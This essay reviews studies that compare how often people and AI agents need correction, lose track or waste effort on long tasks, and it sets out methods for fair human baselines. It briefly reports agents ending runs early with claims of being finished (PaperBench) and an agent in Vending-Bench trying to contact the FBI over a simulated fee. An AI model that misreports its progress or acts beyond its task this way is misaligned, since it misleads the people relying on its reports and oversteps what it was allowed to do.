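*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gives agents projects that freelancers had already done for pay, including design, architecture and video work. People judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The main score is the share of projects where they decide it is.

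The freelancer's work passes by definition because it is the standard for comparison, but that doesn't mean professionals succeed on 100% of these projects. Measuring their success rate would require hiring a second freelancer for each project, giving them the same brief, and asking the same evaluators to compare the two results.

The second freelancer might do quite badly. If both are equally skilled and the evaluators always prefer one result, the second would pass about half the time. If the original was the best of three equally skilled candidates, the second would pass only a quarter of the time. But if evaluators accept anything a client would be happy with, most competent freelancers might pass.

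An agent that scores 40% could therefore be far behind a typical professional, about level or even ahead, because the index doesn't measure how a typical professional would score. For the same reason, the gap between the agent's score and 100% isn't its shortfall from human reliability. The score is still useful for comparing agents with each other, and a client choosing between an agent and the original freelancer's standard of work may not need a human score.

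### How often do people have their code sent back?

Code review provides plenty of data on human work, though not on the same work that agents do. *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* (Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2014) found that projects on GitHub merged about 85% of pull requests. In a sample of the unmerged ones, 13% had been rejected for technical reasons. More often, the change was out of date, duplicated other work or didn't fit the project's plans. If the sample was typical, projects rejected about 2% of all pull requests for technical reasons.

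The Linux kernel is much more selective. Jiang, Adams and German (2013), in *Will My Patch Make It? And How Fast?*, found that only about a third of submitted changes reached a release. Rejection rates depend on the project's standards, who may submit work and whether people discuss their plans before writing the code, so the kernel's higher rate does not mean that its developers are less competent than other programmers.

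Reviewers also reject changes less often than they ask for revisions. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues found that more than 80% of changes at Google went through at most one round of responding to comments. The figure includes changes that needed no revision, so it can't be turned into a correction rate, but it does show that it is unusual for a human change at Google to need several rounds.

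*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. The projects merged about 84% of them, compared with 91% of human pull requests. Of the merged agent-assisted pull requests, 45% needed further changes first.

This seven-point gap is much smaller than the one Whitfill and colleagues found, but developers helped the agents in this study. They chose the tasks, could discard bad attempts before anyone else saw them, and could repair the rest. The 84% is therefore a result for a person and an agent working together, after any corrections the person made. The human and agent-assisted changes also served different purposes, and developers may have given the agents the easier tasks.

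Some corrections come only after publication. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and work that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14 that same day. We can't compare these counts with the rate at which mathematicians correct their papers unless we know how many manuscripts OpenAI released, how serious the revisions were and how closely readers checked both the manuscripts and the mathematicians' papers.

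### How often do users interrupt an agent?

Anthropic has measured how often people interrupt an agent while it is still working. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain, Millar and colleagues, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

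Those percentages are per turn, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's higher figures, which have a different denominator. If each turn had an independent 9% chance of an interruption, a ten-turn session would have a 61% chance of at least one (1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 5% per turn, the chance would be 40%. Real interruptions are probably not independent, because a session that is going badly may have several, but a low rate per turn can still produce a high rate per task.

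The interruption rate depends on how people supervise the agent as well as on how many mistakes it makes, so the higher rate among experienced users doesn't mean that the agent works worse for them. Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Someone who approves every action can redirect the agent by refusing one, and so has less need to interrupt than someone who lets it run and steps in only when something looks wrong.

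Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. McCain and colleagues found that the most common reason, accounting for about a third of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or correct the approach. Other users stepped in because the agent was slow, because they already had what they needed, or because they wanted to do the next step themselves. Counting every interruption as an error would greatly overstate how often agents need correction.

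Data from Anthropic's staff provide better evidence of improvement. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes suggest that the agent needed less help, although the staff may also have become better at instructing it. The fall in interventions alone could have meant that people had stopped checking its work.

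No comparable study counts how often managers or colleagues interrupt a programmer during a task of similar difficulty. Such a count would be hard to interpret because people usually correct each other in conversation, and a programmer who sees a colleague frown may change course before anyone speaks.

### Which of these comparisons are matched?

A matched comparison gives humans and agents the same task, information, tools and scoring. None of these studies matches all four. GDPval and the study by Whitfill and colleagues come closest, because in each the same judges assessed human and AI work on the same tasks.

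| Source | Human result | Same tasks? | Same judges? | Main obstacle to a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's delegated tasks | None reported | No human attempts | No human attempts | Human times are only estimates |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 68% accepted | Yes | Yes | Human changes had already been through review |
| GDPval | About 50% expected for an equal professional | Yes | Yes | The professional also wrote the task |
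| Remote Labor Index | The original product, which passes by definition | Yes | Yes, but only to compare with that product | No second professional |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 91% merged | No | Not for each change | Developers chose and could repair the agent's work |
| McCain and colleagues | None | No human attempts | No human attempts | Interruptions depend on how users supervise |

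## How often do people lose track or put their effort in the wrong place?

A correction rate covers only the mistakes that another person notices. A worker can spend half a day on an idea that fails, drop it and still hand in good work, so the reviewer sees nothing wrong even though the task took far longer than it should have. Two failings of this kind matter most on long tasks. Losing track means forgetting the goal, a constraint or the state of the work during a task. Misallocating effort means spending time or money on a poor approach, or stopping too early or too late.

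Both are hard to see directly, so a study has to count events that indicate them:

| Event | What an observer would record | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | Breaking an instruction that still applies | All instructions that still apply |
| Repeated work | Trying again something that has already failed, with nothing changed | All actions |
| Failed return | Leaving work unfinished for good after an interruption | All interruptions |
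| Abandoned approach | Time on code or experiments that add nothing to the final result | Total working time |
| Wrong decision to stop | Submitting a wrong answer with time left, or carrying on with no prospect of improvement | All attempts |

Trying an approach can be worthwhile even if it is later abandoned, and someone who never abandons anything may be trying too few ideas. Suppose a programmer spends an hour testing a shortcut that has a 30% chance of saving five hours. The expected saving is an hour and a half, so the test is worthwhile, but seven times out of ten the hour will count as time on an abandoned approach.

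Kwa and colleagues sorted AI agents' failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a year later. Giving up or submitting unchecked work accounted for 8 of the GPT-4 failures and 16 of the o1 failures.

Nobody has published the same counts for people. METR has recordings of its baseliners at work, but no study of its tasks reports a human rate for any of the five events. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies that compared how much people and agents achieved on the same task, and from people doing other work.

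### What experts and agents do with more time

Extra hours should help less if a worker wastes more of them. In *RE-Bench*, the source of the research problems in METR's task suite, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared how much extra hours helped people and agents. They recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and ran agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview in the same environments. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a strong solution the researchers prepared.

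With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

Nobody worked for 32 hours. The human figure is the best score from four separate eight-hour attempts, so it doesn't show that people make better use of a long stretch of work. Suppose half of all attempts score 0.2 and the other half score 1. The average is 0.6, but the best of four attempts averages 0.95, because all four score 0.2 only one time in 16. Human scores would therefore rise from 0.6 at 8 hours to 0.95 at 32 hours even if nobody would gain anything from a ninth hour.

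The agents' hours also came from separate runs, and the agents did better with many short runs than with a few long ones. This is indirect evidence that they had trouble building on their own earlier work. The two-hour comparison is probably unfair to the experts, who had planned for eight hours and may still have been reading the code at that point.

About 18% of the expert attempts in RE-Bench scored zero, meaning that eight hours of skilled work produced no measurable progress. This is the benchmark's closest measure of how often people put their effort in the wrong place. Some of those people may have lacked the expertise for the problem, which would make the figure too high, but it also leaves out any hours that successful experts lost to bad ideas.

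Wijk and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and found that agents both lost track of things and put effort in the wrong place. Agents held on to wrong assumptions after their results contradicted them, and some ran out of memory because they had left processes running. No comparable count exists for the experts.

These agents are from 2024, and newer ones do far better. One of the problems tests the allocation of effort quite directly. The agent has to predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller experiments, so it must choose which experiments to use its computing power on. In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 25% of its runs on this problem and Claude Opus 4.6 in 86%, though the 86% is rough because it comes from only a handful of runs. The pass mark is the experts' average score, which about half of them would have reached unless their scores were very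 lopsided, so by early 2026 a leading model had probably overtaken the typical expert on this problem.

### Stopping too early

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, gave people more time. The task was to reproduce the results of a recent machine-learning paper without using the paper's original code. An AI grader checked each attempt against a detailed list of requirements and gave credit for partial work. The human participants had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41% on average after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for o1.

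The agent wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then hardly improved, while the people started slowly and overtook it after about a day.

Most of the models Starace and colleagues tested ended their runs early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. The researchers then changed the agent software to keep models from ending their runs early and make them work in small steps. Across all 20 papers in the benchmark, o1's score rose from 13% to 24%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21% to 16%. Tripling the time limit to 36 hours added less than two points to o1's score. Stopping early had apparently limited o1 to little more than half the score it could achieve, though the new instructions may explain part of the gain. Claude's opposite result shows that early stopping was not a fixed property of AI agents, even in 2025.

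PaperBench matches human and AI working conditions less closely than RE-Bench does. People worked part-time over several weeks, so they could think about a problem between sessions. The human score is the best of three attempts, which leaves out the two weaker ones. PaperBench doesn't report how much of the 48 hours people spent on work they later threw away. Its AI scores come from old models, so they reveal little about how current agents would compare with the same people.

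### Running a business for months

Losing track should be most visible in a very long task whose individual steps are easy. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench* on this idea. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. A full run can involve more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

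Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result, $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476. In several runs, models assumed that an order had arrived before it had, failed to restock and never recovered. In one, Claude decided to close the business, found that it was still being charged the daily fee and tried to report a crime to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson expected such breakdowns when the history of the run outgrew the amount of text the model could take in at once, but they found no clear link, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns.

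Backlund and Petersson tested one person, who had no earlier knowledge of the task, worked for five hours and ended with $844. This was less than Claude's average but better than every model's worst run. One participant can't show that people are steadier than models, though the comparison is often read that way. Even if half of all people eventually lost track of their orders, a single participant would have an even chance of not doing so.

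Andon Labs later released a harder version that simulates a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, and by then total breakdowns like the earlier ones were much less of a problem for leading models. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, but it calculated that figure rather than measuring human players, so the gap doesn't show how far the model was behind a human shopkeeper.

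### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) measures wasted effort more directly than any of these. It consists of small video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then complete a series of levels. At the benchmark's launch, the score for each level compared the number of actions the agent took, a, with a human number, h:

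level score = min(1, h/a)²

The human baseline for each level is the second-lowest action count among first-time players of the game who completed that level. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that also needs 20 scores 100%, one that needs 30 scores 44%, one that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count more: the second has twice the weight of the first, the third has three times the weight, and so on.

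The action count includes repeated moves and dead ends, whatever their cause. It leaves out thinking, so an agent can consider each move for an hour without raising the count.

Current agents score far higher than the leading models of March 2026, which scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard agent software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard software, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

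A score of 70.3% could reflect extra actions on every level or failure on some levels. If an agent finished every level with the same degree of inefficiency, h/a would be √0.703, or 0.84, and the agent would have used about 19% more actions than the human reference. An agent that matched the reference on the first four levels of a five-level game but failed the last would score 10/15, or 67%. Publishing completion rates alongside action counts would distinguish these cases.

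The score also uses a demanding human reference, the second-best player. A person who needed one and a half times as many actions as that player would score 44%, although nobody would say that this person had failed. An agent's 70.3% could therefore be well above a typical player's score. Of all the studies here, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a matched comparison of wasted effort, because people and agents play the same unfamiliar games and the same rule counts their moves. But the games are short, and a wasted move is a much smaller loss than a week spent on the wrong research project.

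### Choosing what is worth doing

People often waste the most effort by picking the wrong project. METR tested a related skill in AI models by having them design AI evaluations. No design in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues was useful to METR's staff, but the results were improving. According to Newsroom America, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must be lower than the standard for a design that METR would use.

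Neither Newsroom America nor Faisal reports a human score on this task. People set the standard and graded the designs, but that doesn't show how often a human researcher's design would pass. Most research ideas, including many from METR's own staff, are probably not useful to METR either. If METR's researchers reject nine in ten of their colleagues' proposals, a model that submits a handful of designs and has none accepted is not clearly worse. Faisal adds that METR had few judgment tasks, which makes progress on them hard to predict.

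People did better than AI on METR's other judgment task, scoring philosophical arguments, but neither account gives the scores. In a similar test, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), experts rated 1,461 critiques of short texts on philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, so ranking the critiques at random scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

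Experts disagree with each other, so perfect agreement is not a sensible target. To measure how much they disagree, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, had four to six people rate about 50 arguments independently and then discuss them for seven to eight hours in total. From this they estimate that even the best possible ratings would score about 85. In August 2026, the highest-scoring models were still well below that. One expert's ratings contain errors too, so models are probably closer to an individual expert's score than to this estimated ceiling.

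A related benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests the ability to choose between research projects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The final set contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the task is to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

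With only 92 pairs, a simple 95% interval for the model runs from about 50% to 70%, so its judgment may have been hardly better than guessing. Two researchers would presumably agree less than 77% of the time on a random pair of proposals, because Baig and colleagues kept only ratings in which the researchers had strong confidence, which removed many of the hard cases. Researchers can also agree and be wrong, since a field can share a mistaken view of which projects are promising.

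These results are consistent with a METR risk report from early 2026, cited by Cooper and colleagues, which found that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts but were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to check and many approaches are quick to try. An agent can do well on such problems despite poor judgment, because a bad idea wastes only a few minutes. This may also be why agents improved so quickly on RE-Bench, where they can measure their score as they work.

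### Do people know when they are wasting time?

A trial by METR shows why people's reports of how they spent their time are unreliable, though collecting them would be much cheaper than watching people work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

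AI increased the time the programmers took by 19%. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output.

This study compared people with and without AI help, so it doesn't provide a human error rate to compare with an agent's. It shows that experienced professionals can use an unhelpful method for hours without noticing. A study that relied on baseliners' own reports of wasted time could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong, as well as its size.

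The slowdown finding is out of date. In METR's follow-up, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed programmers up materially. It also concludes that the true effect is probably larger than in the raw data, because some programmers declined to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it.

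Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer keeps three of the five out of the study, AI saves a total of one hour on the remaining seven tasks, and the measured saving falls to 14%.

The second problem METR names is that many programmers now run agents on several tasks at once. If someone works on three tasks in parallel and finishes them all in three hours, recording three hours for each would triple the total. A count of misallocated effort would have the same problem, because someone waiting for one agent may be doing useful work on another task.

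People are also poor at predicting how long their work will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), psychology students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but they took 55. Only about 30% finished by their predicted date. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60% to 80% of software projects overran their budgets or schedules, by an average of 30% to 40%. The Standish Group's well-known 1994 report put the average cost overrun at 189%, but Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) argued that this figure was far higher than those in other surveys and probably wrong.

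A team that estimates ten days and takes thirteen may have worked efficiently towards an unrealistic deadline, so an overrun does not measure wasted work. Overruns matter here mainly because people use their estimate of the remaining work to decide whether to continue. Someone who always expects to finish within the hour will stay with a failing approach too long. Nobody has measured how often this happens on the tasks that agents attempt.

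METR's estimated task lengths are estimates of someone else's work, so they aren't necessarily too short by about a third. Buehler and colleagues found that the optimism disappeared when people predicted how long another person would take, and that these observers tended to overestimate the time.

### Returning to interrupted work

The evidence is better on how people lose track when interrupted. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) had 300 people repeat a fixed sequence of short steps on a computer, keeping their place from memory. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people then picked the wrong step, and those of 4.4 seconds tripled it, but people still did the steps themselves as accurately as before.

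In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber (2011) studied about 10,000 recorded sessions of real programming work by 86 programmers. The programmers started editing within a minute of returning to the code in only 10% of sessions. In 93%, they looked at other parts of the code first, apparently to remind themselves what they had been doing. This takes time, but it is also how people avoid the errors that Altmann and colleagues observed.

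In *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) followed 24 office workers and found that 57% of their pieces of work were interrupted. The workers resumed about 77% of the interrupted work the same day, after an average gap of around 25 minutes. The remaining 23% doesn't measure how often people failed to return to their work, because it is often sensible to leave something until the next day.

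None of these figures can be used directly in a comparison with agents, because a baseliner paid to do one task has fewer distractions than an office worker, and an agent isn't interrupted by phone calls. The closest an agent comes to an interruption is when the record of its work becomes too long for the model to process and the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The agent then has to continue from incomplete notes, like a programmer returning from a meeting. Unlike the programmer, who knows there was a break and checks the code, the agent may carry on as if the summary were complete.

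Interruptions will matter more as tasks get longer. Someone who does a 40-hour task in eight-hour days has to resume it at least four times. If getting back into the task takes 15 minutes each time, that adds an hour, or 2.5% of the total, which is small compared with the other errors in human completion times. Forgetting a constraint overnight could add far more time, and a record of working hours would not show that this had happened.

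### Slips in routine steps

Engineers who work in human reliability analysis have published human error rates for nuclear power station safety assessments since the 1980s. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the chance of leaving out a step from a short written procedure at about 1 in 1,000 if the operator ticks off each step, and 3 in 1,000 if not. For procedures of more than ten steps, the figures rise to 3 in 1,000 with ticking and 1 in 100 without.

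Even a low rate of missed steps adds up over a long task. At 3 in 1,000, a person doing 100 independent steps has a 26% chance of missing at least one. At 1 in 100, the chance is 63%. But people notice many of their own slips. If they catch and repair nine out of ten, the chance of leaving at least one unrepaired at the lower rate is only 3%. A comparison with agents would therefore have to count both slips and repairs, because a worker who makes more slips but catches nearly all of them may be more reliable.

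These rates describe trained operators following a written procedure, which is very different from finding a bug in unfamiliar code. HEART, Williams's method from the 1980s, covers a wider range of work. It gives an error rate of about 2% for routine, highly practised tasks and 16% for complex tasks that require a high level of understanding and skill. The analyst then multiplies the rate to account for conditions such as time pressure, which can raise it by a factor of up to 11. At half the maximum effect, the factor is 6, so a 2% rate becomes 12%. The same factor would raise the rate for a complex task to 96%, which shows how crude the method is outside the settings engineers designed it for.

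One of the success curves Barry tried when analysing time horizons capped every agent's success rate at 99.5%. The cap was inspired by research estimates that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks, though he notes in METR's account that he did not consider the exact number carefully. METR's baseliners failed 5% of the single-step tasks, five to ten times that rate. Some of those failures may have been wrong answers to questions that needed specialist knowledge, whereas the research concerns actions people already know how to do. Error rates from control rooms are therefore a poor substitute for watching people do the agent's task.

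## How can humans and agents be tested on equal terms?

Most published human baselines are too weak to support a comparison of human and AI error rates. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's agents. They compared each one with a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines, which they based on earlier research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, although developers often claim "super-human" results.

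*HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmark entries for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a human score, but only one stated a time limit for the human participants. Some of the others may have had no limit. A time limit may matter little for a question about an image, but METR's eight-hour limit shows that it can determine who finishes a long task.

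*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) draws on experimental psychology to address this question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology. The table applies the main recommendations of both to long agent tasks.

| Item | General advice | On a long agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Recruit people from outside the research team and report their qualifications | State how well they know the project |
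| Sample size | Report how many people took part and how much their results varied | Give the number of people per task as well as the total |
| Instructions | Run a small pilot to check that people understand the task | Give the agent the same final wording |
| Incentives | Pay fairly and test the rate in the pilot | Make sure people don't earn more by switching to easier tasks |
| Analysis | Compare people and AI on the same tasks and measures | Count failed and unfinished attempts |
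| Reporting | List the resources people had and every difference from the AI test | Include AI tools, breaks and help from others |

AI developers follow such advice unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. The developers reported many of the details in the criteria inconsistently, and a few others were missing from all three developers' reports.

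Cowley and colleagues suggest leaving out trials that people may find too hard or frustrating, because participants might lose interest, but this would undermine a study of human failures. METR's single-step tasks have a low human failure rate partly because METR screened them in a similar way. Researchers who want to know how often people fail should drop a task only if it is broken.

### When unequal tests look like unequal ability

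Psychologists who compare people with other animals have long argued about whether a difference in results comes from the animals or from the test. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) examined nine studies in which researchers claimed that children have social abilities that apes lack. In all nine, the researchers tested the apes in cages and the children outside them, using different procedures for the two groups. The children had also grown up with human gestures such as pointing, while most of the apes had not.

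One of these studies tested whether apes and one-year-old children would stay where they were and gesture towards something out of reach, or first move as close to it as they could. About half the children pointed without moving closer, but none of the ten apes did. However, the toys were less than two metres from the children, while the food was six metres from the apes. In a separate study, Leavens and other colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the children's distance, and about half gestured without moving closer. Distance may therefore explain most of the difference between the species.

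Differences in preparation can make AI tests unequal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on agents, notes that people sometimes get instructions and practice rounds while models get neither. In an autonomy evaluation, the agent may have the advantage instead, because its developers may have adjusted its software on dozens of similar tasks, while a human baseliner is using the submission system for the first time.

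A fairer test can also confirm a difference. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of Nim, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts can't produce its sounds, so researchers taught Nim sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a real limit than a failure to speak would have been.

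Firestone distinguishes competence (what someone knows or can do in principle) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). To compare competence, he recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to each.

Employers mostly care about performance rather than underlying skill. A skilled programmer who is tired still makes mistakes that someone has to fix. A study meant to inform decisions about work should therefore remove limits that exist only in the test, such as an unfamiliar submission page, and keep those that people and agents would also face at work.

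A fair test also requires motivated participants. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* lists motivation as a precondition for comparing species, along with the ability to perceive the materials and handle the apparatus. METR's baseliners met the other two conditions, but METR attributes their low success rate on long tasks to weak incentives.

Researchers also need to measure human success instead of assuming it. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* concerns a simulated world with puzzles based on animal experiments. Earlier researchers had assumed that people would find these puzzles easy, but the controls or the need for quick reactions could make them harder than the real-life versions. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. Researchers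 would be doing this if they assumed that a professional would finish every 20-hour task.

### Setting the terms of a long task

People and agents should get the same brief, files, background documents and definition of success, but they don't need identical tools. *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring outputs the same way. It allows evaluators to prompt each model differently when measuring its best performance. By the same reasoning, a person could use a graphical editor and an agent a command line, as long as neither can get information the other can't. Both should have the same web access, since either might find a published solution.

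Whether people may use AI depends on the purpose of the study. If their completion times are used to measure a trend over several years, they should work without AI. Otherwise, if new AI tools halved the time people needed for every task, an agent's 20-hour horizon would drop to 10 hours even though the agent had not changed. But an employer choosing between an agent and a programmer needs to know how programmers perform with the tools they now use.

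*Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues for more "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI solve tasks together. These evaluations are useful for judging AI as an assistant, but they can't provide a human error rate, because the AI causes some of the errors and prevents others.

Recruiting people to work without AI is becoming harder, as METR found when some programmers refused to do so in its follow-up study. Becker, Rush and colleagues think that a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed to the refusals (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Studies should therefore report how many people refused and pay enough to attract those least willing to give up AI.

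A 20-hour task also needs rules for breaks and sleep. Making someone finish it in one sitting would mostly test their endurance. More realistically, researchers could limit people to eight hours a day, count only the hours they work, and report the number of days separately. Some people will think of a solution overnight, and the hours worked won't include that time, so researchers should ask about it each morning.

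Both people and agents should be able to keep notes, but whether to help their memory further depends on what the study measures. Cowley and colleagues tested how well people and an image classifier could recognise a kind of object after seeing one example. The researchers showed people blurry reminders of earlier images so that differences in memory would not affect the result. A study of whether people and agents lose track of what they are doing should give only the reminders that a normal job would provide.

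Time limits should be long enough for slow workers to finish. For a task that usually takes 20 hours, a 40-hour limit would cut off fewer attempts than a 20-hour limit. People and agents should know the limit in advance and get the same instructions about when to stop.

Giving humans and agents equal time can produce a very different comparison from giving them equal budgets. An expert paid $250 an hour costs $5,000 for 20 hours. If an agent's attempt costs $100, the same money buys 50 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%.

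But somebody has to find the successful attempt. If an expert needs half an hour to check each one, checking adds $125 per attempt. The $5,000 then pays for only 22 attempts, with a 90% chance of at least one success. In practice, the chance would be lower, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

The main result should compare one attempt by a person with one attempt by an agent. If researchers also report the best of several attempts, they should use the same number for both, and whoever picks the best should not see the hidden scores. Saving the work at regular intervals would show how well the person and the agent were doing at different times and costs.

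A fair test also needs a rule for who may help and when. One person could act as the client for both people and agents, answering questions from prepared notes and reviewing the work at agreed stages, such as after the plan and after the first working version. Reviewing at stages works better than reviewing at fixed hours, because an agent may do in twenty minutes what takes a person a day. Further attempts without a client would show how well people and agents do alone.

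### How to count the errors

A study of correction, losing track and misallocated effort could follow these steps:

1. Record people's screens and commands, and save the agents' full transcripts. Convert both into the same kind of log, listing commands, file changes, test results and messages.
2. Remove the agents' written reasoning. People's thoughts leave no record, so an agent that rejects five ideas in writing would otherwise seem to waste more effort than a person who rejects them silently.
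3. Hide which logs come from agents. Put messages into a neutral style and show the order of events without clock times.
4. Write the rules for classifying errors before looking at the results, and try them out on practice tasks.
5. Have two people, called coders, classify the events in each log independently. A third settles their disagreements.
6. For each error, note who noticed it, whether they repaired it and how much time it cost.

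The horse Clever Hans shows why the third step matters. Mitchell retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were real. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners had been unknowingly signalling when he should stop tapping.

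Even honest coders can be biased. They may see the same false start as sensible exploration if they think a person made it, and as confusion if they think an agent did. Even when they aren't told who did the work, they will sometimes recognise an agent, for instance because it edits thirty files at once. Researchers should therefore ask coders to guess whether a person or an agent did each piece of work, and should publish how often they were right.

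The rules also have to separate errors from ordinary work. A message or edit from the client would count as a correction if it redirects, repairs or sends back the work, but not if it answers a question the brief left open. A person or agent would count as losing track if they did something that contradicted an instruction, or a fact about the state of the work, that they had already seen according to the log.

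Misallocated effort is the hardest to classify, because coders know how the attempt turned out. They should judge each decision by what was known at the time, and count only the time after a competent colleague would have changed course. For example, if someone spends three hours on an approach that fails, but test results after the first hour showed it couldn't work, the last two hours would count as misallocated.

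Coders can agree most of the time and still disagree about the errors. Suppose two coders each review 200 short sections of a log and mark 20 of them as errors, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 180 sections, or 90%, because most sections contain no error. A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If both coders marked 10% of sections at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With agreement this low, the coders would need clearer rules before anyone relied on their counts.

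Error rates should also be measured per human-equivalent hour, that is, per hour a person would need to do the same work. Agents work faster than people, so errors per hour of running time would make them look much worse. The table shows an invented task that takes a person 20 hours and an agent two.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Times the worker lost track | 3 | 4 |
| Working time | 20 hours | 2 hours |
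| Rate per hour of working time | 0.15 | 2 |
| Rate per human-equivalent hour | 0.15 | 0.20 |

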